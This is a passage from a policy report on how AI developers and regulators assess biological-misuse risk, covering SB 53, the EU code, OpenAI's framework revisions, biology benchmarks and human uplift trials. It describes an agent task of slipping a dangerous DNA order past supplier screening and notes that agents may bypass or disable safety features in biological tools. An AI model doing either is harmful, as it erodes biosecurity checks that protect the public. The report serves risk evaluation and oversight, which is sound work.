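An innocent explanation is that the legal document is short and was never meant to cover everything. When OpenAI (2026) announced that document, it called the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach and said that the Preparedness Framework includes practices beyond what the law requires. Even so, the firmer promises are in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI has not named as its framework under the law. The attorney general could argue that both documents count, since SB 53 defines a framework broadly as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and OpenAI says that the two together describe its practices. OpenAI could answer that it has publicly identified which document is the legal one. The ban on misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic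 risk would apply to the voluntary document either way, but its good-faith exemption makes it a weaker tool.

Defenders of flexible rules reply that a legislature can't write good thresholds for a technology that changes this quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that even without safeguards, its most advanced models were not yet capable of posing severe biological risks. Later that year it released a product with the High safeguards switched on. A threshold set by statute in the spring could have been wrong by the autumn, and amending a statute takes much longer than editing a company document.

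Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes an earlier, more prescriptive bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to have safety protocols and a way to shut a model down completely before they began training it, along with yearly outside audits. Critics called the shutdown requirement technically infeasible, and the governor vetoed the bill. SB 53 lets companies write their own rules, partly as a compromise to get a law enacted.

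A vague threshold is also somewhat risky for the company. If Larkfield's trial shows a gap of 8 points and its limit is 20, the company can cite that limit in court. A company that promised only to prevent "meaningful" assistance would have to argue, perhaps after an attack, about what "meaningful" means.

That is an incentive to be precise, but probably a weak one as long as nobody has been sued. The argument about flexibility is also narrower than its supporters suggest. It gives a legislature a reason not to choose the number itself, but the legislature could still require the company to choose one. California could have taken the same approach as the EU code, which requires measurable tiers without saying what they should measure or where they should lie, and lets a company revise them as the science improves.

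It is hard to judge from outside how well this works in Europe. OpenAI says in its Frontier Governance Framework that its CBRN tiers quantify what models can do, but the published table contains no quantities. The description of Tier 2 repeats the High threshold, including the word "meaningful". The examples beside it help a little. They include the kind of advice a specialist would give in person, and information that a non-specialist would struggle to find in manuals or online. The unredacted version at the AI Office may contain numbers.

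### OpenAI's revision of April 2025

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, labelled a beta and dated December 2023, made development and deployment depend on which of four risk levels a model fell into, from low to critical (OpenAI, 2023). METR records that OpenAI rated two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, as medium risk because they could help experts with operational planning for known biological threats.

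Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework drops the low and medium levels, which OpenAI said "were not operationally involved" in its work. It keeps the High threshold, which concerns novices and known threats, and the Critical threshold. OpenAI also stopped tracking nuclear and radiological abilities as a full category and made them a subject for further research, because it could not study nuclear weapons development properly without access to classified information. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the update was meant to sharpen its focus on the risks that matter most and strengthen the requirements for reducing them.

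Although deleting a level that triggers nothing removes no safeguard, the public lost an early sign that a model had begun to help experts when OpenAI dropped its medium level in April 2025. The 2026 document restored a lower tier but did not really restore that signal, because Tier 1 covers both a model that is barely better than a search engine and one that "lowers barriers to experts".

Critics focused more on two other parts of the revision. On safeguards at the High level, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* is positive about the general direction but finds it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice", even though one stated purpose of the revision was to make requirements firmer. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of a statement that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

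The full clause is more careful than that line. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that the rival had done this. It could then lower its safeguards only if doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it would have to acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival. These are real limits, and the duty to announce the change is a good one. But the condition about overall risk is weaker than it sounds, because a second dangerous model adds comparatively little risk once another is freely available. The condition is therefore easiest to meet when the situation is worst. Staying more protective than the rival is also a low standard if the rival has almost no safeguards.

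The clause is also hard to reconcile with California's definition of catastrophic risk, under which a rival's chatbot doesn't count as another source of the same information. OpenAI did not repeat the clause in the Frontier Governance Framework.

### What the law requires when a framework changes

SB 53, which was not yet law in April 2025, now requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year. If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. No official has to approve the change, and the law does not define "material", forbid weaker thresholds, or set a standard for the justification.

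The 30 days run from the change, so a company could loosen a threshold, release a model under the new rule the next day, and publish the rule and the reasons for it almost a month later. Whether that would break the law depends on whether the duty to "comply with" the framework refers to the published version or the one in force inside the company, which the statute doesn't specify. The published version is the more natural reading, because a duty to follow an unpublished document would defeat the purpose of publication. OpenAI has adopted the same 30-day period in its Frontier Governance Framework and also promises to put material changes before a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

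The EU code requires more. Companies must give every update a version number, a date and a changelog explaining what changed and why, and must get the new text to the AI Office within five business days. They must also reassess the framework every 12 months, or sooner if they have grounds to think that it no longer works or that they are not following it. Such grounds could include a serious incident or a new way of training models. Samwald and colleagues divide this assessment into what are in effect the questions of adequacy and conduct: whether the framework is appropriate for the risks expected over the next 12 months, and whether the company has followed it, including any lapses and the reasons for them. The company answers both questions itself.

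The framework must also stay "state-of-the-art", which under the code means going beyond accepted best practice, so a European regulator has grounds to object when a company weakens a threshold. California's attorney general would have to find something misleading in the company's justification to object.

Neither set of rules can guarantee that a revision comes in time. In the 2025 text, OpenAI said it expected to update the Preparedness Framework again before any of its models reached a Critical level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, reports preliminary evidence that an upcoming model might have reached that level in hacking, though not in biology. The next version of the framework was still in preparation. OpenAI had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's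 *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), and conceded that a framework written largely in 2023 was out of date for models that can hack on their own.

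## Testing what the model knows and can do in biology

Once a developer has set its capability thresholds, it has to find out whether its model has reached them. It can't run the real task, so it uses capability evaluations, which test the model on separate parts of the problem, ideally with the model's safeguards switched off. Most of these tests need only a computer, so the developer can repeat them for every new model at a small fraction of the cost of a trial with people.

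### From a misuse scenario to a set of tests

A developer begins with a scenario that describes the attacker, what they already know and what they would have to do. Larkfield's might be a science graduate working alone who wants to produce a known agent. The graduate's main steps would be to make a plan, obtain materials, do the laboratory work and release the agent. The company then looks for tests relevant to each step. For example, questions about failed experiments are relevant to the laboratory work, and tasks with DNA design software are relevant to planning and deciding what to order.

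*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) recommends choosing tests that match successive steps on one pathway to harm, so that the results together show how much of the pathway a model could handle. Its three tasks leave some steps out. Some steps can't be tested well on a computer. For example, a model's written answers can't show whether a graduate using the model would keep cells alive for three weeks.

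The company would need different tests for a different attacker. A state laboratory doesn't need help with basic technique, so those tests would cover new designs. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a sceptical paper, calls for more precise threat models and warns against mandating tests that lack theoretical validity. This is reasonable, because a biology score means little until someone specifies which obstacle the model might help an attacker overcome.

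Once the developer has its tests, it tries to get the best performance it can from the model, compares the scores with those of human experts, and decides whether the model is below the threshold, above it, or too close to it to tell.

### Question sets

The best-known test is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published in 2025. They developed its 322 questions, many of which include images, with 57 virologists, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. The questions cover practical laboratory problems, and the writers tried to choose ones that a web search wouldn't answer. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, a figure quoted in Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*.

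That low score is partly due to the marking. A question might describe a cell culture that keeps dying and list eight possible explanations, three of them right. An answer gets the mark only if it picks those three and no others. If the judgements are independent, someone who judges each explanation correctly 83% of the time would get all eight right about 23% of the time (0.83^8), and someone who is right 92% of the time would do so about 51% of the time. So a model can double the experts' score with a fairly modest advantage on each explanation.

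SecureBio has since built similar tests on other subjects. The table gives two sets of results. SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and newer OpenAI models have since replaced it. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compares the company's model, Beam, with 12 other open-weight models, which anyone can download.

| Test | Subject | Expert reference | GPT-5.5, pre-release | Best of 13 open-weight models |
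| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical virology | 22% | 52.0% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work with pathogens of high concern | 31% | 64.7% | 61% (Beam) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Routine laboratory methods | 33% | 56.2% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| World-Class Biology | Rare specialist knowledge, in written answers | 14% | 53.2% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |

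The VCT reference is the experts' average. The other three are scores that SecureBio reports as better than the median or mean expert.

The last two columns are not strictly comparable. SecureBio gave GPT-5.5 the full VCT with images, while Reflection gave Beam 107 text-only questions from a revised version, on which experts scored 21.1%. Both models scored 52%, but because the tests differed, this does not show that they are equally good at virology.

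LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, is a broader set of multiple-choice questions meant to test whether a model would make a useful research assistant. Epoch AI's review covers its sections on laboratory protocols, DNA and protein sequences, cloning and interpreting figures. A high score on these is weak evidence of danger, because ordinary biologists want the same help. A very low score is more useful to a safety assessment, since a model that can't follow a routine protocol is unlikely to be much help with a harder one.

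### Written answers

Some tests require the model to write its answer from scratch instead of choosing from a list, because an attacker would have no list containing the right answer. World-Class Biology has 96 questions of this kind, based on research scenarios. For each one, experts wrote a marking scheme listing what a good answer must contain and which scientific errors would spoil it.

Specialists mark such answers well but slowly, and a developer may have thousands of them, so most developers would like a model to do the marking. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, tried this on step-by-step instructions for common laboratory procedures. The instructions were relevant, but Persaud and colleagues concluded they would need a more rigorous study to know how accurate the automatic marker was. One difficulty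 was writing a marking scheme that accounted for the order of the steps, which matters a good deal in a laboratory.

Reflection used three models as graders and accepted the majority verdict. All three were versions of models it was also testing. This may not have changed the ranking, since each grader had only one vote, but human graders would not have had this weakness. Having experts grade a sample would show whether it affected the results.

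### Agents with biological software

ABC-Bench has three tasks for agents, which are models that can run software, search the web and work through a task in many steps. In one, the agent designs short pieces of DNA that a supplier could make and a laboratory could join together. In another, it writes a program that makes a laboratory robot join such pieces. The third tests whether an agent could get a dangerous order past a DNA supplier's safety screening.

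For comparison, Liu and colleagues hired biologists who could also program, gave them up to five hours per task and paid them $200 for each one they finished. The biologists averaged 33% on the design task, 22% on the screening task and 20% on the robot task. All eight models beat the median biologist on all three. Some models scored 100% on the design and robot tasks, which rely on published methods. The models did worst on the screening task, which has no published method.

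Only 9 to 13 people attempted each task, and some of their mistakes were in programming rather than biology. The models therefore seem to have beaten biologists at biology done through code. That still matters for misuse, because having to write code is one barrier to using these methods.

Liu and colleagues also tested the robot task in a real laboratory. OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote the program, and a human assistant ran it and pasted any error messages back to the model. All three attempts produced the intended DNA. The model succeeded less often in simulation, apparently because it did not always check its work there. A test that leaves the model to work alone may therefore underestimate what it could do with someone to run its programs and report errors.

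By November, three of the open-weight models in Reflection's comparison were scoring 100% on the design task. The best score on the screening task was 46.2%. Each task used only ten sequences, so small differences between models mean little.

A harder question is whether an agent can operate specialised biological models such as ESM3, the protein model whose legal status is in dispute in Europe. Lee, Worland and colleagues tested seven models on this for the research organisation RAND in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (2026). Many scored around 80% when naming a suitable tool for a given function, but all seven did worse when choosing one for a realistic design problem. In case studies with ESM3 and one other tool, agents could complete basic operations, but most failed some of the time, often because they mishandled data. Giving the agent more biological information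 did not reliably help, and on one task many models seemed to do worse with it.

Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a July brief from an association of AI companies, explains why agents that use biological tools need their own tests. Specialised tools are hard to use because the user has to pick the right one, prepare the inputs, write scripts and interpret the output. An agent that does this work lets more people use existing biological methods, even if it adds nothing to biology itself. The brief also warns that experts could use agents to combine several tools into designs they would not have managed by hand. A company that tested the agent and the tool separately could miss both effects.

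The Forum recommends testing whether agents can choose and run tools over many steps, rebuild a restricted tool from published papers, and restore abilities that a tool's developer deliberately removed. It also cites experimental work suggesting that safeguards inside the tools won't be enough, since an agent may bypass or disable them. The recommendations are sensible, but the Forum calls its brief preliminary and proposes no particular test or pass mark.

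### Open-ended probing by specialists

Fixed tests can reveal only what their writers thought of, so developers also let specialists question the model freely. Three SecureBio scientists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours conversing with pre-release versions of GPT-5.5. One described a set of samples and a research aim and asked the model to propose experiments. Its plan largely matched a study the researchers had already done but not published, so the model can't have simply reproduced it from its training data. The model also correctly interpreted two of the study's figures.

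The scientists also found that the model misread a published paper and defended the mistake until somebody pointed it out. They judged that the model probably gives novices limited help because it keeps risky conversations general, but that an experienced person might still benefit from high-level advice about which parts of a project are hard. A multiple-choice test would not have shown that the model defended its mistake or that its usefulness might depend on the user's experience.

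Such probing is hard to reproduce. Three other scientists might have asked different questions and formed a different impression, and there is no score for comparing GPT-5.5 with the next model. Probing is better for finding what a fixed test should measure than for showing that a model is below a threshold.

### Drawing out the model's full ability

A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. Efforts to bring out an ability, which evaluators call elicitation, include giving the model good instructions, suitable software, enough time to reason and sometimes extra training on the task.

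Refusals make it hard to measure what a model can do. For the GPT-5.5 tests, OpenAI switched off the filters around the model, but the model still refused many requests. On ABLE, SecureBio's set of nine agent tasks on protein design, refusals were so frequent that SecureBio could draw few conclusions. Counting refusals as wrong answers can understate what a model knows, while leaving them out means comparing models on different questions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test and outscored GPT-5.5 on the rest. Developers can avoid the problem by testing a "helpful-only" version, which they train to follow instructions but not to refuse.

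The chance of success also depends on the number of attempts. If a model solves a task 10% of the time, someone who tries five times has about a 41% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9^5), assuming the attempts are independent. On the screening task, Beam averaged 27.9%, but 51.6% when Reflection counted only the best of three attempts at each sequence. The higher figure is more realistic for users who can tell a good attempt from a bad one, which experts often can and novices often can't.

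Trivial faults in a test can also lower a score. Reflection found that some models copied a stray dollar sign from the instructions into their answers, which made the marking software treat those answers as missing. Reflection corrected for this, but a developer that wanted a low score would have had little reason to look for such a fault.

Readers can judge a developer's elicitation only if the developer describes it. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists what eight AI companies had disclosed about their elicitation alongside the EU code's requirements. Useful details include the number of attempts, the tools the model had, and whether the testers used a version without refusals.

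### Ruling a danger out and ruling it in

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, are much better suited to ruling out a danger than to establishing one. A developer can rule out a danger by showing that the model cannot do something the attacker in the scenario would need it to do. Showing that the model would make harm more likely also requires evidence about all the other steps in the scenario.

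A test can become less informative as models improve, as an invented example shows. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model could give novices serious help. A model that could would pass a certain virology test 95% of the time. When the test was new, a model that couldn't would have passed only 10% of the time, so a fail was good evidence of safety, cutting the company's estimate from 20% to about 1.4%. Models have since become so knowledgeable that even one that couldn't give novices serious help would pass 90% of the time. A pass now tells the company almost nothing, raising its estimate only from 20% to about 21%.

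Frontier models are now in this second situation. GPT-5.5 outscored every expert who had taken the VCT, and all 13 open-weight models beat the expert reference for work with dangerous pathogens. A company can no longer use such tests to argue that its model knows too little to be dangerous, but the scores don't establish that the model is dangerous either. A novice with a model that scores 52% on written questions may still be unable to run a laboratory, which an expert who scores 22% can do. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, novices with models did no better on the full sequence of laboratory tasks than novices without them, although the models of that period were already outscoring virologists on written tests.

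Critics conclude that only trials in real laboratories can settle the question. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* accepts that such trials would provide the strongest evidence but defends benchmarks as weaker evidence that is still useful. The practical case for benchmarks is strong, since a laboratory trial takes months and companies now release models every few weeks. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* adds that models are unlikely to cross a single clear threshold into dangerous ability in biology, because a user still has to get materials and do physical work. If that's right, a company that waits for one decisive score will respond too late.

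A company's decision in this situation depends heavily on the comparison it chooses. Beam scored highest of the 13 models on dangerous pathogens, at about twice the expert reference, but Reflection still rated Beam's biological risk "Limited". It reasoned that comparable open-weight models could already do as much, so releasing Beam would add little. It also cited refusal tests and a trial with 20 people.

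Comparing a model with its rivals is a fair way to estimate what one more release adds. But every developer can make the same argument in turn, and the general level of ability rises with each release even though no single model ever counts as the cause. California's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't count rival models as an alternative source, so a developer covered by that law would have a weak case if it relied on Reflection's argument alone.

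### Faults in the tests

Researchers call a test saturated when it has become so easy that it no longer separates good models from better ones. The usual sign is a cluster of scores at the top. On the pathogen test, the five leading open-weight models all scored between 60% and 61%. The highest achievable score may be well below 100% if some of the answers are disputable, though one cluster of scores can't prove that. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, looked for saturation with item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how hard each question is and how well it separates stronger from weaker models. They found that many tasks no longer give useful information. Recent progress was concentrated in the difficult tasks, which researchers think matter most for real risk. An average over the whole test would therefore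 hide the improvement that a regulator most needs to see.

Leaked questions make a model look more capable than it is. If a test's questions, or close copies, were in the training data, the model may be repeating memorized answers. Testers can check for this by writing new questions of similar difficulty and seeing whether the score falls. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes a related fault in tests that use DNA or protein sequences. A program can sometimes solve these from simple statistics, such as the length of the sequence, rather than from what the sequence does. Testers can check for that by running a very simple program on the same test.

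Missing expert baselines are easy to spot because the report gives a percentage with nothing to compare it to. ABLE has expert scores for only three of its nine tasks. Where a baseline does exist, it may rest on few answers, because experts often answer only the questions in their own field. One of the experts behind the World-Class Biology baseline answered just two questions.

The most important fault for the safety claim is that all these tests leave out tacit laboratory skill, or measure only the part that people can put into words. A model may be able to explain why a culture died, but the person at the bench may not notice that it is dying. A model can therefore score high on these tests without improving people's results in a real laboratory, and only a trial with people can reveal that gap.

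In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026), Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia with about 15 years in and around biodefence, reviewed hundreds of papers on benchmarks, human trials, DNA screening and company frameworks. The review focuses mainly on what the tests measure and how far that is from an estimate of real-world risk. The gap is large, because a benchmark score is not the probability of success at any step of an attack and can only help somebody guess one or two of those probabilities. SecureBio, whose tests all the leading US developers have cited, similarly says in its *2025 in Review* that how scores translate into changes in real-world risk is an open question.

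*Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026), an issue of Turner's newsletter, proposes a way to narrow the gap. Researchers would record in detail how participants use a model during a trial, then look for benchmark tasks that match the points where people succeeded or failed. Developers could run those tasks on each new model as "correlates of uplift", without repeating a trial that costs millions. Vaccine researchers similarly use antibody levels as a stand-in for protection. In both cases, the relationship may not hold for a product that works differently from the one in the original trial.

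### What the EU code requires of the evaluation

The state laws let developers decide how to run their tests. The EU code sets standards for testing, which the European Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026, according to Kodama and Chen. Evaluations must be rigorous enough for other researchers to reproduce, and developers must explain how far the test conditions differ from the real world. Elicitation must match what the attackers in the scenario could do. If they could give the model software or retrain it, the testers should do so too.

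The code also covers what the testers need:

- **Access:** the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, its internal signals and written reasoning.
- **Information:** relevant details of the training data, the model's standing instructions and earlier test results.
- **Staff:** people who combine technical skill with knowledge of the subject, for example through a PhD or three years of relevant work.
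- **Computation and engineering:** enough for long runs and repeats, and for finding bugs or refusals that artificially lower a score.
- **Time:** at least 20 business days for most risks and methods.

Most of these conditions are qualified by "adequate" or "as appropriate", and the 20 days are a recommendation. Outside evaluators should get the same conditions. SecureBio had access to the GPT-5.5 versions from April 2 to April 9, six working days at most, but never to one without refusals. The Commission could not yet enforce the code then, and SecureBio already had finished tests, so it needed less time than a team starting from nothing. But the refusals left the protein design results unclear, and a helpful-only version would probably have fixed that without more time.

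The code also lets a company use benchmark scores to skip some of this work. A new model can count as "similarly safe or safer", and so not need outside evaluators, if it scores no higher than an older model that has been fully assessed and the company has no other reason to expect more risk. This is reasonable as long as the scores still distinguish between models. On a saturated test, a much more capable model could score the same as the older one and qualify.

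## Testing whether people do better with the model

Most capability thresholds are about what people could do with a model's help. An uplift trial measures this directly by comparing people who have the model with people who don't.

### How to build a trial

Participants should resemble the attacker in the developer's scenario. Between June and August 2025, Hong and colleagues ran the largest laboratory trial so far. They wanted novices, so they accepted only people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. About four-fifths were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use models as well. If participants had chosen their own group, the keener or more able ones might have ended up together.

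The comparison group should have whatever an attacker without a model would have. In this trial, that meant search engines, videos, textbooks and scientific papers. The organisers blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search results. They let people read forums but not post, and blocked email and messaging, because help from other people could have skewed the comparison. The other group had all this plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Everyone took a four-hour course on using models before being randomly assigned to a group.

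The tasks must be safe but require similar skills to the dangerous work. Hong and colleagues chose three core tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence: growing human cells, joining pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. They added a pipetting exercise and an RNA measurement. Participants got a goal but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

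Organisers should define success before they start. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome in advance as the share of people who completed all three core tasks, and the staff who measured the samples didn't know whose they were. After the trial, they cut the pass mark for virus production to a fifth of the original because they had given participants too little starting material to reach it. They did this before they knew which results came from which group, so they couldn't have used it to favour either one.

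The last choice is how long a trial should run. This one had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, with no homework allowed. Participants had time to fail and try again, though a patient attacker could take longer.

### What happened in the laboratory

Only nine of the 153 people finished the core sequence. The table also gives results for each task, with counts derived from the differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues published.

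| Task | Internet only (76 people) | With models (77 people) | Ratio of success rates (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pipetting | 59 (77.6%) | 63 (81.8%) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells | 42 (55.3%) | 53 (68.8%) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Joining DNA | 14 (18.4%) | 12 (15.6%) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 9 (11.8%) | 14 (18.2%) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 5 (6.6%) | 8 (10.4%) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
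| All three core tasks | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

A ratio of 1 means no difference, and every interval includes 1. But people with models did better on most secondary measures. They succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, 79.7% of those with models succeeded at cell culture, against 62.5% of the others, a statistically significant difference. This is weaker evidence than the main comparison because it excludes people based on their attendance after random assignment.

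Hong and colleagues also split four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The group with models was ahead on 21, but the steps follow one another, so a group that gets ahead early in a task will tend to stay ahead. In a further analysis, they pooled all five tasks and estimated that models multiply the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They turned to this analysis because so few people had finished, so the result is more a reason to run another trial than a finding in its own right.

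The records suggest why the models didn't help more. The models could give usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but for the DNA task they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with models therefore asked for materials sooner but didn't get the right ones any faster. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and two-fifths of the people with models never uploaded a photograph. But those who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so it isn't clear that more use would have changed much.

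Hong and colleagues report several limits to their trial. They supplied the laboratory and the materials, simplified some of the work, and never asked anyone to carry out the whole project from start to finish. The results for single tasks are hard to interpret because people chose what to work on, and nobody could start on the virus before succeeding with the cells. More practised users, or models connected to better tools, might do better. For these reasons, Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. They also acknowledge that the trial was too small for its main question, given how few people finished.

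### How large an effect the trial could have detected

Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish the core sequence. With about 75 people per group, they would have had a 90% chance of detecting a gap that large. The work turned out to be much harder than they expected.

A standard approximation gives the smallest difference that a trial has a good chance of detecting:

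difference ≈ 2.49 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with the model, and n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. The square root is the typical size of the gap that chance alone produces between two groups. The 2.49 is the sum of two numbers: 1.645, which keeps the rate of false alarms to 5% in a test that looks only for improvement, and 0.84, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Since p₂ appears on both sides, the easiest method is to try values until they agree. Trying 20% for the group with models gives

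2.49 × √( 0.066 × 0.934/76 + 0.20 × 0.80/77 ) ≈ 0.134

and 6.6% plus 13.4 points is 20%. So the trial could reliably detect a tripling of the success rate, and not much less. The exact test that Hong and colleagues used is a little stricter, so the true figure is slightly higher. Put another way, with five successes in the internet group, the model group would have needed 13 for a significant result.

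The same formula shows what other group sizes could detect if 6.6% of people succeed without a model.

| People in each group | Success rate with the model that the trial would probably detect |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 50% or more |
| 77 | About 20% |
| 250 | About 13% |
| 1,000 | Just under 10% |

A trial would therefore need about 500 people in total to have a good chance of detecting a doubling. Larkfield had 12 people in each group and a success rate of 25% without the model, so it could reliably have detected only a rise to about 70% or more.

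This is why "no significant difference" doesn't mean "no uplift". A significance test only checks whether the gap is too big to put down to chance. Hong and colleagues calculated that if models had doubled the odds of finishing (from 6.6% to about 12%), the trial would have had a 36% chance of detecting the effect, and so a 64% chance of missing it. If models had no effect, the result would be non-significant about 95% of the time. Someone who had thought these two possibilities equally likely, and who learned only that the difference wasn't significant, should lower their belief in a doubling from 50% to about 40%. The actual counts, with one fewer person finishing in the model group, are better evidence and would lower it to roughly 30%, which is a substantial drop but far from ruling out a doubling.

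The trial does provide strong evidence against a very large effect. The interval for the core sequence has an upper limit of 2.62 times, so a fivefold increase from mid-2025 models is implausible. Many specialists had expected a large effect. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to forecast the result: virologists, biosecurity experts, and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was 12% without models and 27% with them. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%.

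Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters for the probability that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2% once the forecasters knew the result. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found 25% succeeding with models and 5% without. These are guesses about a rare event, but recording them before the next trial is useful because nobody yet has a result to explain away.

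### Trials with written plans

Having people write a plan is much cheaper than having them carry one out. In 2024, RAND had 15 small teams plan an attack, some with a model as well as the internet, and graded their plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares the published trials, reports that RAND found no significant difference between teams with and without a model (p = 0.64). If the model made no difference, a gap at least that large would still occur 64% of the time by chance. The models also refused some of the teams' requests, which would have hidden part of any effect.

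In a larger trial published the same year, OpenAI gave 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students a research version of GPT-4 that refused less often. On a ten-point accuracy scale, the model added 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because the models are so old, but the larger gain for experts weakly supports the worry that trials with novices alone miss something important.

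Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists Anthropic as the only one of seven developers to have disclosed an uplift trial by July 2025. It presumably counted only trials of recent models, since it lists none for OpenAI. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. People with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the internet group, and those with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. In groups that small, one or two unusually able people can change the average a lot. Scoring 2.53 times as high also doesn't mean producing 2.53 times as many working plans, since a plan can earn many more points and still fail at one essential step.

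Anthropic has since tested experts too, in two 2026 uplift trials of Claude Mythos Preview, one on a virology protocol and one on a catastrophic scenario. PhD-level biologists with the model averaged 0.64 out of 1, against 0.37 for those with only the internet. This time the difference was statistically significant, though the graders considered none of the plans fully workable.

The trial that Reflection AI ran before releasing Beam shows how one person's score can distort the results of a very small trial. Twenty people without a science background had five hours to plan how to make a known dangerous virus. Ten had Beam and ten had Kimi K3, a rival open-weight model. The Beam group averaged 0.4 points and the Kimi group averaged 6.6. But 17 of the 20 people scored zero, and one person in the Kimi group scored 56. Without that person, the Kimi average would have been about 1.1.

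Reflection acknowledges the outlier and the lack of statistical significance, yet concludes that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". The trial can't support that conclusion because no participants worked with the internet alone. It could only measure whether Beam helps more than Kimi K3. The low scores do suggest that a novice with either model is unlikely to write a good plan in five hours, but a real attacker would have more time.

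### Why results on a computer look so different

The largest effects come from work that people can do entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 57 novices worked on eight sets of problems, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. On questions about dangerous pathogens, they scored 41.3% with models and 10.4% without. On a DNA design task, they scored 77.8% with models and 16.7% without. Experts with only the internet had also been tested on four of the sets, and novices with models beat them on three.

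Novices with models also beat novices without them on seven of the eight sets. On the eighth, a long virology problem, the two groups scored about the same. For that problem, the organisers had given everyone the scientific paper that explains the method, so a model could no longer help by finding it. This supports the idea that much of the uplift on such problems comes from finding and interpreting the right source. However, the organisers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, which makes this result less reliable than the others.

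A less obvious weakness of the trial is that ten people did all the written and multiple-choice work, alternating between having access to models and not. This removes differences in ability from the comparison, but the findings still depend on how those ten people happen to use a chatbot.

The models often did better alone than with a novice. On routine molecular biology, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, and novices with models scored 25.3%. A person can succeed in a test like this by copying the model's answer, so the trial partly measures what the model knows and how much people trust it. Laboratory tasks such as growing cells can't be completed by copying an answer. This probably explains most of the gap between the fourfold gains on a computer and the near-zero result on the core laboratory tasks, and it means that a written-plan trial can't replace a laboratory one.

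### Why trials lag behind the models

Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, by which time companies had replaced most of the models it had tested. One of the researchers, writing for METR (2026), counted four frontier launches during the eight weeks of laboratory work alone. The trial took four people more than a year to set up and run, including designing and piloting the tasks, getting ethical approval and recruiting 153 participants. Companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

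People who can organise such a study well are scarcer than the money to run one. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million METR estimates for the LAB-Bench benchmark. Adding another model costs little once the participants are in place, so it makes more sense to test several companies' models together than to run a trial for each release.

### Three ways to deal with the lag

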